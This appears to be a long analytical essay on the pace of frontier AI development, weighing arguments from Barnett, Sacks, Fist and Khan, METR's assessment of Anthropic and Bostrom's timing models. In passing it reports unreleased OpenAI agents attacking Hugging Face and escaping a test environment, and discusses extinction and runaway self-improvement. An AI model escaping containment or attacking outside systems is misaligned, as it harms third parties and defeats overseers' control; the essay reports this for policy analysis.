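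Evidence that AI is already producing this growth is thin. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until spring 2026 and still advises him, credited AI with much of the job growth in May 2026, when employers added about 172,000 jobs. One month's total isn't enough to separate AI's effect from everything else that affects employment. Growth also depends on firms using AI, so the argument from growth favours horizontal deployment first, and vertical scaling only to the extent that firms can use what the newer systems offer.

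Barnett thinks that benefits of this kind, to billions of people already alive, should decide the matter. He gives little weight to the next billion years because he thinks nobody can predict them. Experts with plenty of data still disagree about what a housing policy will do in twenty or thirty years, and almost nobody would support a war because of its supposed benefits in the distant future. He would likewise judge AI by effects that people can foresee.

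Barnett is arguing against Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom estimated that if people settled space, the future could support far more than 10^23 human lives. Even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction would then be worth more than billions of lives saved by faster technology. Barnett replies that this holds for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but not for AI, because systems capable of destroying humanity would presumably go on to build their own civilisation. He would still count that as a disaster for the people killed, but not as the loss of the whole future. This won't reassure people who doubt that AI systems could be conscious. Barnett thinks their doubt rests on an unjustified belief that only biology can produce moral value. He adds that even people with this doubt would need to show that a delay would permanently change the future rather than just postpone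 a world run by AI.

A reader can reject all of that and still accept his case for looking at the near term. But that case doesn't justify speed by itself, because Barnett also counts the possibility that AI kills everyone within a few decades as a near-term effect. His support for speed therefore depends on two factual judgements, that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to prevent it. He supports the second by citing aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He believes that language models are improving in the same way and sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a deception. The Hugging Face attack doesn't prove deception, but it shows that models which behave well in most conversations can behave quite differently when they work as a swarm of agents.

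All of Barnett's historical examples are technologies whose failures left most people alive to learn from them. The examples also support wide use more than rapid improvement. A reader agreed with him that people adapt to a technology as it spreads, but pointed out that adapting is harder when the technology changes very fast. If experience makes AI safe, developers need time with each generation of models, and faster progress gives them less time.

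Another reader asked who had given AI companies the right to risk 8 billion lives. Barnett answered that all moral decisions come down to what individuals find acceptable, and that he sees little moral difference between causing harm and allowing it. The first point doesn't tell us which individuals should decide. The second is stronger, because a government that delays a cure also imposes on patients who never agreed to the delay. But nobody can opt out of an extinction risk the way a patient can refuse a dangerous operation. Barnett's reply is a reason to consider the people whom delay would harm, but it doesn't justify letting a few companies weigh the harms for everyone. The polling that Rodriguez cites suggests that many Americans would vote for more caution.

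### Protection from other catastrophes

Waiting is risky if something else can destroy the world in the meantime. Suppose pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers unrelated to AI have a probability b of ending civilisation each year, and advanced AI would remove a fraction f of that danger. Each year of delay then adds b × f to the total risk. Judged by these risks alone, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers transition risk (the probability that the arrival of very powerful AI ends in permanent catastrophe) by more than that. With invented values of 0.1 per cent for b and one half for f, a year's delay would have to lower transition risk by more than 0.05 percentage points.

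That is about 4 million expected deaths among people alive today if the catastrophe kills everyone, fewer than the top row of the table gives for a full year's delay. For someone who counts only those people, this argument adds little to the first one unless the yearly danger is much higher than 0.1 per cent. Someone who cares mostly about future generations would give this argument more weight than the first, because any added chance of extinction would matter far more to them than a one-year wait for better medicine.

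AI can also add to the dangers it is supposed to reduce. Sacks himself described Anthropic's model Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon". Washington and Beijing both worry that AI could help people build bioweapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). For a while, f could even be negative. Supporters can reply that defenders would have the advantage if they got new systems first and used them to repair software or develop vaccines before anyone attacked. This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, and for using existing models to watch for outbreaks and find security holes. It supports faster vertical scaling only where defenders need abilities that no present system has and can use them before attackers do. It is hard to see how a more capable model would do much to prevent nuclear war, and a race to build one could make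 war more likely.

### The argument from national lead

The Trump administration mainly argues, on its page introducing the *AI Action Plan*, that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable" in the White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). At the plan's launch, Sacks called the consequences of losing "unthinkable", Fortune (2025) reported.

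Sacks has also defined winning in terms of market share. He told an audience in Pittsburgh that the United States will have won if American companies have, say, 80 per cent of the world market in five years, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*. If the Chinese company Huawei has that share, he said, something will have gone very wrong. GovCIO Media reported that he wants American technology to become "the standard" and warned that refusing to work with the Gulf states would push them towards China. All of this concerns horizontal deployment, so a country could have the best model in the world and still lose by Sacks's measure if most customers preferred a cheaper one.

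By June 2026 he was also arguing about vertical scaling. He told Fox Business that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", and that an AI regulator modelled on the one for medicines could make the United States lose the race. If the whole American industry stopped for six weeks while China continued, it would lose between 15 and 23 per cent of such a lead, and a six-month pause could use up all of it. Estimates of the lead vary, however, and Alberto Romero thinks China is too far behind for Amodei's plan to endanger the West's position.

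It is less clear what a lead of that size would achieve. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a slight advantage in models would turn into military domination. He points out that manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to make those irrelevant, nobody should assume the United States would still control it. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, argues that China is closing the gap, but not because of heavy American regulation.

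Rivals can also shorten a lead by copying. A developer that shows something to be possible saves its competitors a lot of searching, and DeepSeek's example suggests that a follower can catch up cheaply. The administration's plan deliberately makes some copying easier by encouraging American companies to publish their models' weights, because open models could become global standards. That helps American market share, which Sacks emphasizes, but shortens the vertical lead. Supporters of speed can answer that a lead needs constant renewal because rivals keep copying it, which implies that the race would never end. They can also answer that even a few months could be decisive if AI systems were building their successors, but this requires fast recursive self-improvement, the development that makes Amodei want to slow down.

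If both countries slowed equally, the lead would stay the same, so the argument gives no reason for the world as a whole to go faster. Sacks rejects a pause because he thinks China would not join. "It's pretty clear they're not going to stop," he said, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Each government has portrayed the slowdown as a gain for the other side, and they can't both be right. In a post reprinted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*, Trump wrote that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. Romero quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

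### Who wants more than the default pace

Opposing a slowdown is different from wanting more speed, and the best-known advocates combine the two in different ways.

| Advocate | Position on speed | Kind of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Favours acceleration, with adequate safety measures, but argues mostly against delay | Both, with most of the benefit from more capable general-purpose agents |
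| Trump | Wants active measures to speed AI up, and opposes attempts to "control" it | Both |
| Sacks | Promoted the same measures in office, and now mainly opposes compulsory limits | Both, though he measures victory by market share |

Barnett's essay doesn't say how fast AI progress should be or what should change to reach that pace, which one reader asked him. He defends a "presumption of liberty" and asks whether anyone would have been better off if Britain had industrialised more cautiously. Both are arguments against slowing progress, but neither requires speeding it up beyond the default pace. His estimate of the deaths caused by delay does support speeding it up. If a year's delay leads to up to 40 million deaths, getting AI a year early would prevent as many, provided that hurrying adds no risk.

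Trump's government has actively supported AI development. Trump signed orders to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI, and the July 2025 plan calls for removing regulations that get in the way. New data centres can serve either kind of progress, since companies use them to train models and to run them for customers. In public, Trump accepts some need for caution. In September he said "we can put guardrails" on AI but complained that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management.

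He has left most of that management to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with him that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei signed it and called it only "a start".

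Sacks could accept slower vertical scaling at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies he considers to be at the frontier, as long as no government required it. In January 2026 he called American pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury", according to Fortune (2026), and in September he told CBS, "I do not want to stop. I want to proceed safely." But The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reported that he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" when they called for pacing. He argued that if their unreleased models were dangerous enough, they should slow down on their own, without waiting for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. He also thought they had commercial reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could expose them to enormous legal claims and customers don't want unpredictable models.

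## The case for leaving the pace unchanged, and the dispute over what is coming

Sacks would let the companies slow down if they chose to. A stricter form of non-interference is for nobody to push the pace of frontier AI in either direction. Here, "unchanged" means accepting the default pace wherever it leads. There are three separate reasons to hold this view: perhaps nobody knows enough to choose a better pace, perhaps anyone able to set the pace would have dangerous power, or perhaps society already has time to adapt because new technology spreads slowly.

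### Ignorance, power and slow adoption

To improve on the default pace, a government would need to know how much danger another year of progress adds, how much of that danger people could remove if progress were delayed by a year, and how many patients would die waiting for treatments. Estimates of the extinction risk alone range from 2 per cent to above 90 per cent. Even Nathan Lambert, who likes the idea of pacing, thinks nobody can measure the frontier. If planners are as likely to make the pace too fast as too slow, interfering has drawbacks and no expected benefit.

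But the default pace comes from competition among a few companies, not from anyone's judgment that it is wise. Each company keeps much of the profit from moving faster and bears only a small part of the risk, so the pace is probably too fast. Moving too slowly is also easier to correct than moving too fast, which could cause extinction. Defenders of the default can answer that agencies rarely give up powers, so a mistaken slowdown could last for decades. That is a good reason to be wary of an open-ended restraint, but a weak argument against a delay with a fixed end.

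Critics worry that a body able to hold back the best AI systems would have too much power. It would have to see inside every leading company and stop whatever it thought dangerous, and whoever controlled it could favour friends or keep the strongest systems for themselves. Hammond replied to such critics that liberalism began when people deferred to a higher power to preserve their freedom and avoid killing each other. The coordinated delays he favours would also come from an agreement within the industry, of a kind the American Defense Production Act allows, rather than from a new regulator.

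Mowshowitz grants that there are reasons to fear a group with the means to steer AI, but denies that refusing to create one would keep power dispersed. He doubts that a liberal order of humans would survive if the top company were many research cycles ahead of the next. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, explain how such a gap could open. Companies already appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. If capability doubles once a year, a three-month head start makes the private model about 19 per cent more capable than the public one. If it doubles every month, the private model is eight times as capable. Many people would still fear a government more, because a company can't tax or arrest anybody, but how reassuring that is depends on how capable the company's systems become.

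Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the third reason in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They wrote in spring 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that outperforms people at a wide variety of tasks) would not be a milestone like the atomic bomb, which everyone could see had worked and which changed the war at once. AGI has no clear threshold to observe, and a new system changes the economy only as people adopt it. Adoption takes time because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to write laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread, and growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3 per cent a year. On this view, the pace of adoption limits the effects of more capable systems, so nobody needs to slow their development.

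Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on the access and authority people give it. They therefore reject the idea of a critical point after which humanity could no longer stay in control. They do not expect any country to keep a decisive lead either, because hundreds of thousands of people in private companies understand the technology and the knowledge spreads quickly.

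Some dangers, however, can arise before AI is widely adopted. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. A single person with a dangerous virus could also do serious harm, and Fist and Khan point out that AI models can already design working viral genomes and outperform virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. Protective equipment and vaccines have to reach nearly everyone, so slow diffusion could hurt defenders most. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction suggests controlling laboratories, materials and computer access instead of the pace of AI. This is sensible, but such controls can fail, as they did in July when OpenAI was unable to keep its own agents inside a test environment it had built for them.

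Adoption can also be fast in particular places even when the average is slow. In his newsletter *Noahpinion*, the economics writer Noah Smith cites research on electrification and computerised machines. He reads it as showing that a technology makes its contribution quickly once it becomes useful enough for a given purpose. AI research may be such a purpose. People who do it write code all day, need nobody's permission to try a new tool, and build the tool themselves.

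### Preparing to slow down without slowing

Fist and Khan identify three claims in the employees' July letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to slow down would be a good safeguard. They take these claims seriously enough to recommend acting now to make a slowdown possible, but not seriously enough to recommend slowing down yet.

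Their evidence for the first claim covers two skills: software engineering and research taste, which is the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. On engineering, they cite task horizons that double about every seven months, although the recent rate is faster than this long-run average. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which its models now clearly beat people at speeding up the training of AI models when given the same amount of time. On taste, they cite an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, where models improved performance by 97 per cent and two human researchers improved it by 23 per cent over a similar period of five to seven days. The sample was very small, with only two researchers and one problem, and Fist and Khan say the evidence on taste is less clear than the evidence on engineering.

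Fist and Khan are also unsure how much automation would speed up progress. A shortage of computing power or data, or the growing difficulty of research, could hold progress to its current rate. Skills that AI systems learn on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work. They therefore want measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. This is like buying insurance. If being caught unprepared would do 100 times as much harm as preparing, then preparing is worthwhile for anyone who puts the chance of serious danger above 1 per cent. A sceptic could accept this reasoning and still think the danger unlikely.

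Someone who fears the power to set the pace will object that governments use the tools they have, so building the means to slow AI makes a slowdown more likely, even an unnecessary one. The strength of this objection depends on the tool. A duty to report accidents does little harm if AI turns out to be manageable, while an agency with authority to stop training runs could do a lot of harm if the wrong people controlled it. Fist and Khan hope that good preparation would eventually let AI progress faster and spread more widely than it does today. Mowshowitz adds that people who haven't prepared will still try to slow AI if they become frightened enough, but clumsily, using whatever tools they have.

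People who want a slowdown now make the opposite objection, that the signal to act may come too late. If automated research speeds up gradually, governments could wait for clear evidence and still have years to respond. If it takes off within months, the evidence for slowing down might arrive at the same time as the systems governments had hoped to delay. All the arguments for leaving the pace alone have a similar weakness. Planners' ignorance, a company's head start and slow adoption are easier to tolerate if the default pace stays near today's. The case for non-interference therefore depends largely on a forecast, and forecasters disagree most about recursive self-improvement.

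### When progress would run away

AI can speed up AI research without causing a runaway. Software efficiency is how much capability developers get out of a fixed stock of chips. When it doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which raises research capacity. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each doubling takes more work than the last. If capacity grows by a factor of g with each doubling and the required work grows by a factor of d, each doubling takes d/g times as long as the one before it.

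If g is larger than d, each doubling takes less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If d is larger, progress keeps slowing down, even with AI doing all the research. The times below use invented values for d and assume that AI has taken over the research, the first doubling takes 12 months, and g is 2.

| Work required for each doubling, compared with the last | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All ten (a 1,000-fold gain) |
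|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 27 days | Under 4 years |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 times | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 7½ years | 33 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, so evidence of growing difficulty doesn't by itself rule out a runaway. In the top row, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into 48 months, but physical limits would stop progress first. The practical question is how far progress would get before reaching those limits.

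A shortage of chips could stop the loop early. The table assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but research also needs experiments, which take computing power. If doubling the researchers while the chips stayed the same raised output by only 41 per cent, g would be 1.41. Each doubling in the top row would then take 6 per cent longer than the last, and there would be no runaway. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the outcome depends on whether chips and researchers are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other, and the loop dies out. If they are substitutes, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing their experiments better and choosing them more carefully. The paper concludes that it isn't obvious which is the case.

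Progress outside software may also strengthen a software feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which advances in one field of research make other fields more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Both effects can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. A software loop too weak to sustain accelerating progress by itself might therefore do so when combined with better chip design and rising revenue, though probably more slowly, because chip factories take years to build.

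Nobody has measured g and d well enough to say which row is closest to the truth. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Eth co-wrote, concluded from the available evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts still disagree wildly. Some expect software alone to compress several years of progress into one, while others think AI will speed up research until a shortage of chips or good ideas limits it.

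### The argument from public evidence

Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist, argued in September that no intelligence explosion is imminent. In Smith's summary, Naam said that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short chunks of the research process, and that each gain in capability should speed up automated research by less than the last. He added that accelerating progress would take exponentially more computing power and money, and that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In a later post, he argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

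It matters that AI does mostly short tasks, because people have to choose them, check the results and combine them. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than five times as fast, however quick the AI is. That limit rises as AI takes on longer tasks, and it disappears only with full automation. So Naam's first point is good evidence about the speed of research now, but weaker evidence about its speed in 2028.

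The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but emphasise its cost. Smith reports their finding that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. Rising costs are evidence that d is greater than 1, but all three rows of the table already assume that. A forecast also needs g, which is hard to observe while people still direct most of the research. Rising costs affect funding more directly. If investors stop paying for ever larger projects, the default pace could slow before AI can do the research alone.

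Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, expects AI systems to improve at AI research as they have at mathematics. In every field where developers can check answers and give AI systems thousands of rounds of practice, he writes, the systems went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field, because much of it consists of persistently trying a huge number of fairly obvious ideas. By his estimate, AI systems already work at about ten times human speed, and since they don't sleep or take weekends off, an automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a person. But an automated researcher would still have to wait for experiments to finish. Mathematical proofs don't require experiments, so mathematics may be a poor guide to how quickly AI research will progress.

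Naam's claim that progress had not accelerated was open to dispute when he made it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including straight lines and curves that bend sharply upwards, to past data on four measures of capability, and tested how well each predicted held-back results. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures. But it attributed the acceleration to models that reason step by step, and a single good idea like that can speed up progress without a feedback loop.

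### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The most direct evidence came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent over eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, internal surveys, and counts of the code employees produced. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

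METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

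The estimate depends a good deal on the method. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says that last gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported two further warnings from METR. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration.

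METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The guess draws partly on what staff told METR about their own work, and the various figures for "speed-up" measure different things:

- In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.
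- In July METR (2026) had worked from the company's code instead. If employees write 8 times as much code as before, and coding used to take up half their time, a standard economic model puts their research output at √8, or about 2.8 times the old level. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.
- The index measures the pace of the models' improvement, which should rise by less than employees' output because research also needs computing power.

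Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a rough way to convert faster work by staff into faster AI progress. Its author guesses that if employees did everything four times as fast, AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast. METR's figures, which are that the pace of progress has doubled and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, imply that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. By that conversion, Anthropic's staff would already be working more than four times as fast. The author had thought it very unlikely that the company's models at that time made staff four times as fast, and wrote that believing it would halve the expected wait for AI to match people at AI research, from five years to two and a half. The conversion is only a guess, but it explains why a doubling alarmed people who had been sceptical of the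 much larger numbers in staff surveys.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR also says much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team.

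Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are believable, and they point to a lasting difficulty, since the evidence that would best settle whether AI research is accelerating out of control would also help a rival speed up.

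METR's estimate of the speed-up is higher than Anthropic's own figure of 1.7 for a recent release because it includes models that the company has not released, Infobae reported. METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and said that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that the rate of progress hasn't changed, apart from one jump. Naam may therefore have read the public evidence reasonably and still been wrong about Anthropic. A government that follows Fist and Khan's advice to wait could make the same mistake.

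METR's findings make it hard to deny that AI is speeding up AI research, at least at one company, but they don't establish a runaway, in which progress keeps accelerating. If good AI assistants doubled the speed of research once, progress would be faster but then hold steady at the new pace. One year of data can't distinguish that from a runaway. METR was told that people still drive most of the research with AI's help, though it saw signs that AI working alone would soon play a larger part. It found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in that finding.

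Forecasts based on this kind of evidence still differ by years. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on its own automation and projected that Claude would lead internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In a simple METR model that Fist and Khan cite, AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Even full automation wouldn't settle the matter, since the bottom row of the table assumes it too.

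### Whether the dispute should decide policy

Smith doubts that any of this should determine what governments do. Yet in his introduction to Fist and Khan's article, he says there is a substantial chance that AI will kill most people on Earth within a decade or two through engineered viruses.

His first reason for doubt is that if an explosion starts at some level of capability, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing an explosion would take a complete halt, which he doesn't believe anyone could organise. He also thinks that AI safety research could keep up with steady progress but not with an explosion, when superintelligent systems would be deciding questions of safety themselves.

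People who want a slowdown would dispute that two to five years are worth so little, since safety research done before the explosion might determine what kind of system goes through it. Smith's arithmetic also covers only the approach to the threshold. Limits on the use of AI in AI research would still apply after it, when each month of delay would hold back far more progress. But he is right that a modest slowdown helps very little if nobody can use the time well and nothing restrains the explosion once it starts.

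Smith also questions whether an intelligence explosion would be more dangerous than the progress already under way. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and nobody calls that an intelligence explosion. If progress continues at its present steady rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. This weakens the case for leaving the pace alone, because even if Naam, Garicano and Imas are right that there will be no explosion, the present pace might still be too fast. Their argument removes one reason to slow down, but the systems that companies build by ordinary means would still pose risks.

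### The same speed under two names

Eth says that almost everyone who signed the July letter wants better chatbots, doctors and science, but doesn't want superintelligence in 2027. Nick, a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote that many opponents of the letter want the same things. He said the supporters expect a much stranger near future and want it to come slightly later, once people have worked out how to control it. Ball's slowdown would still leave progress much faster than today, and could satisfy many people who see themselves as on the other side. Mowshowitz concludes that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations about how fast AI will progress and what future systems will be able to do.

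Suppose two people would both be happy with twice today's rate of AI progress. One expects the rate to stay where it is if nobody acts, so campaigns to speed AI up. The other expects it to reach ten times today's rate, so campaigns to slow it down. Both could support a rule that capped progress at twice the present rate. The first would expect the cap never to matter, and if that forecast was wrong, AI would still progress at the speed both wanted. The old worry about power would remain, because they could still disagree about whether to trust anybody to measure the rate and enforce the limit.

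This doesn't reconcile everyone. Soares would reject superintelligence at any speed, and Trump objects to losing ground to China, however fast AI advances. Mowshowitz himself lists disagreements that a shared forecast would not resolve, including how dangerous a given level of capability would be and what governments and companies could do about it.

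## Why shared ethical premises do not settle the question

The disagreements on Mowshowitz's list are still about facts. On ethics, the people arguing about pace are often closer than they sound. Most of them could accept four premises:

1. Human extinction would be terrible.
2. Deaths that better medicine could prevent matter.
3. People everywhere should share in the benefits of AI.
4. Nobody should impose serious risks on others carelessly.

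Barnett wants faster AI progress but agrees that it would be a disaster if AI killed everyone. Amodei wants slower progress but cites the benefits of AI as a reason not to pause. Accepting both premises doesn't settle how fast AI should advance. The danger of extinction is a reason to wait only if waiting makes extinction less likely, and preventable deaths are a reason to hurry only if faster AI would prevent them. Choosing a pace therefore requires estimates of both effects.

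### Directions that many values favour

Shared premises can still guide some policies. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) looks for goals that people with different values would all have more reason to pursue if superintelligence were coming. It asks how the weight a person now gives to a goal, such as economic equality, should change in a world about to build superintelligence. The paper calls this a "vector field" approach. A vector field is like a map with an arrow at every point. Here, each point represents the weights a person gives to different goals now, and the arrow shows how those weights should change. Where the arrows are parallel, people with different values should all shift their priorities in the same direction.

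The approach works well for sharing the gains. If world output grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 level, 5 per cent of it could pay everyone $40,000 a year. Someone who opposes a basic income today because it would cost a lot and pay little could support one on those terms without caring more about poverty. Bostrom and colleagues add that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence, or where. Most people would therefore gain from agreeing in advance to share the proceeds, much as they gain from insurance.

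The paper's list of goals that deserve extra weight includes both "expeditious progress" and "AI safety", because superintelligence could bring unusually large benefits and unusually large dangers. It also includes avoiding turbulence, since governments often take years to agree on laws and treaties and could not keep up with very rapid change. "Expeditious progress" combines two aims: reaching safe superintelligence eventually, and reaching it soon enough for people now alive to benefit. According to the paper, the relative weight of these aims depends on a person's values. The paper also favors safety techniques that don't cause excessive delay, but how much delay is excessive depends on how much safety it would add. The paper gives reasons to care more about both speed and safety than in ordinary technology policy, but it doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

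### The break-even for a year's delay

A simple example with two views about whose interests count shows what such a rate would depend on. On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, here those already alive. On an impersonal view, the value of all lives counts, including those of people who may never exist.

Suppose that launching superintelligence today would carry a transition risk of 10 per cent, that 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and that a successful launch would give every survivor a very long life. If the launch happens now, each person has a 90 per cent chance of that long life. If it happens in a year, each person must first survive the year and then survive the launch. Writing p₀ for the risk today and p₁ for the risk after a year, waiting is better on the person-affecting view if

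(1 − 0.0075) × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

If the risk from launching now (p₀) is 10 per cent, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk (p₁) to below about 9.3 per cent. That is a cut of about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 0.75 × 0.9. The 0.75 is the percentage of people who would die during the wait, and it is multiplied by 0.9 because they would have had only a 90 per cent chance of surviving the launch.

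On an impersonal view, a far smaller cut in risk is enough to justify a delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, the 2003 essay that Barnett was arguing against, Bostrom wrote that every year of delay in settling space wastes an enormous amount of energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. But if people could use galaxies for one billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of the total, while one percentage point of extinction risk would lose a hundredth. Avoiding that one point would justify a delay of ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the figure at over ten million. By the same arithmetic, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by even a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

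That figure ignores the chance that something else ends civilisation during the wait. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a 2021 model by Binder that includes this danger. In the model, it is worth waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background hazard, and then launching. If safety means the chance that the launch succeeds, the same rule also gives the 0.7 points. On the person-affecting view, the hazard is an individual's chance of dying that year, while on the impersonal view it is humanity's chance of being destroyed that year by something AI would have prevented. If the chance of such destruction were 0.05 per cent a year, as in the earlier example of other catastrophes, a delay would have to cut transition risk by about 0.045 points a year to be worthwhile, which is about a fifteenth of the person-affecting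 figure.

The following table applies the example to a world of 8 billion people.

| Choice | Transition risk | Chance that humanity survives the launch | Expected number of people alive today who get the long life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 90% | 7.20 billion |
| Wait a year, and the risk rises | 10.2% | 89.8% | 7.13 billion |
| Wait a year, and the risk falls slightly | 9.7% | 90.3% | 7.17 billion |
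| Wait a year, and the risk falls a lot | 8% | 92% | 7.30 billion |

If delay raised the risk, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead, both views would favour launching now. If delay cut the risk by more than 0.7 points, both would favour waiting. The two views conflict only when the cut is smaller than that, as in the third row, where waiting makes humanity slightly safer but leaves fewer of today's people alive to benefit.

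People with the same ethics can disagree much more than this. If someone who holds the person-affecting view puts the transition risk at 1 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove about three quarters of that risk to be worthwhile. If another person with the same view puts it at 40 per cent, close to Drake Thomas's estimate, removing just over 1 per cent of that risk would be enough. How quickly the risk would fall is also uncertain. In the model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), earlier months of delay are worth more than later ones, unless stronger models make later safety research more productive.

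The example simplifies a great deal. It treats the launch as a single event, though companies would probably release such systems in stages. It assumes that superintelligence would save everyone still alive, including the very ill. If it could save only some of them, a smaller cut in risk would justify the delay. The example also assumes that a failed transition would kill everyone, though some people might survive it or suffer something worse than death. It gives no value to the extra year of ordinary life before the launch, an omission that matters little if success brings centuries of life but a lot if it brings only a few more years.

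### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom works out a fuller version of the person-affecting calculation. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, because everyone now alive will die within some decades unless medicine changes radically.

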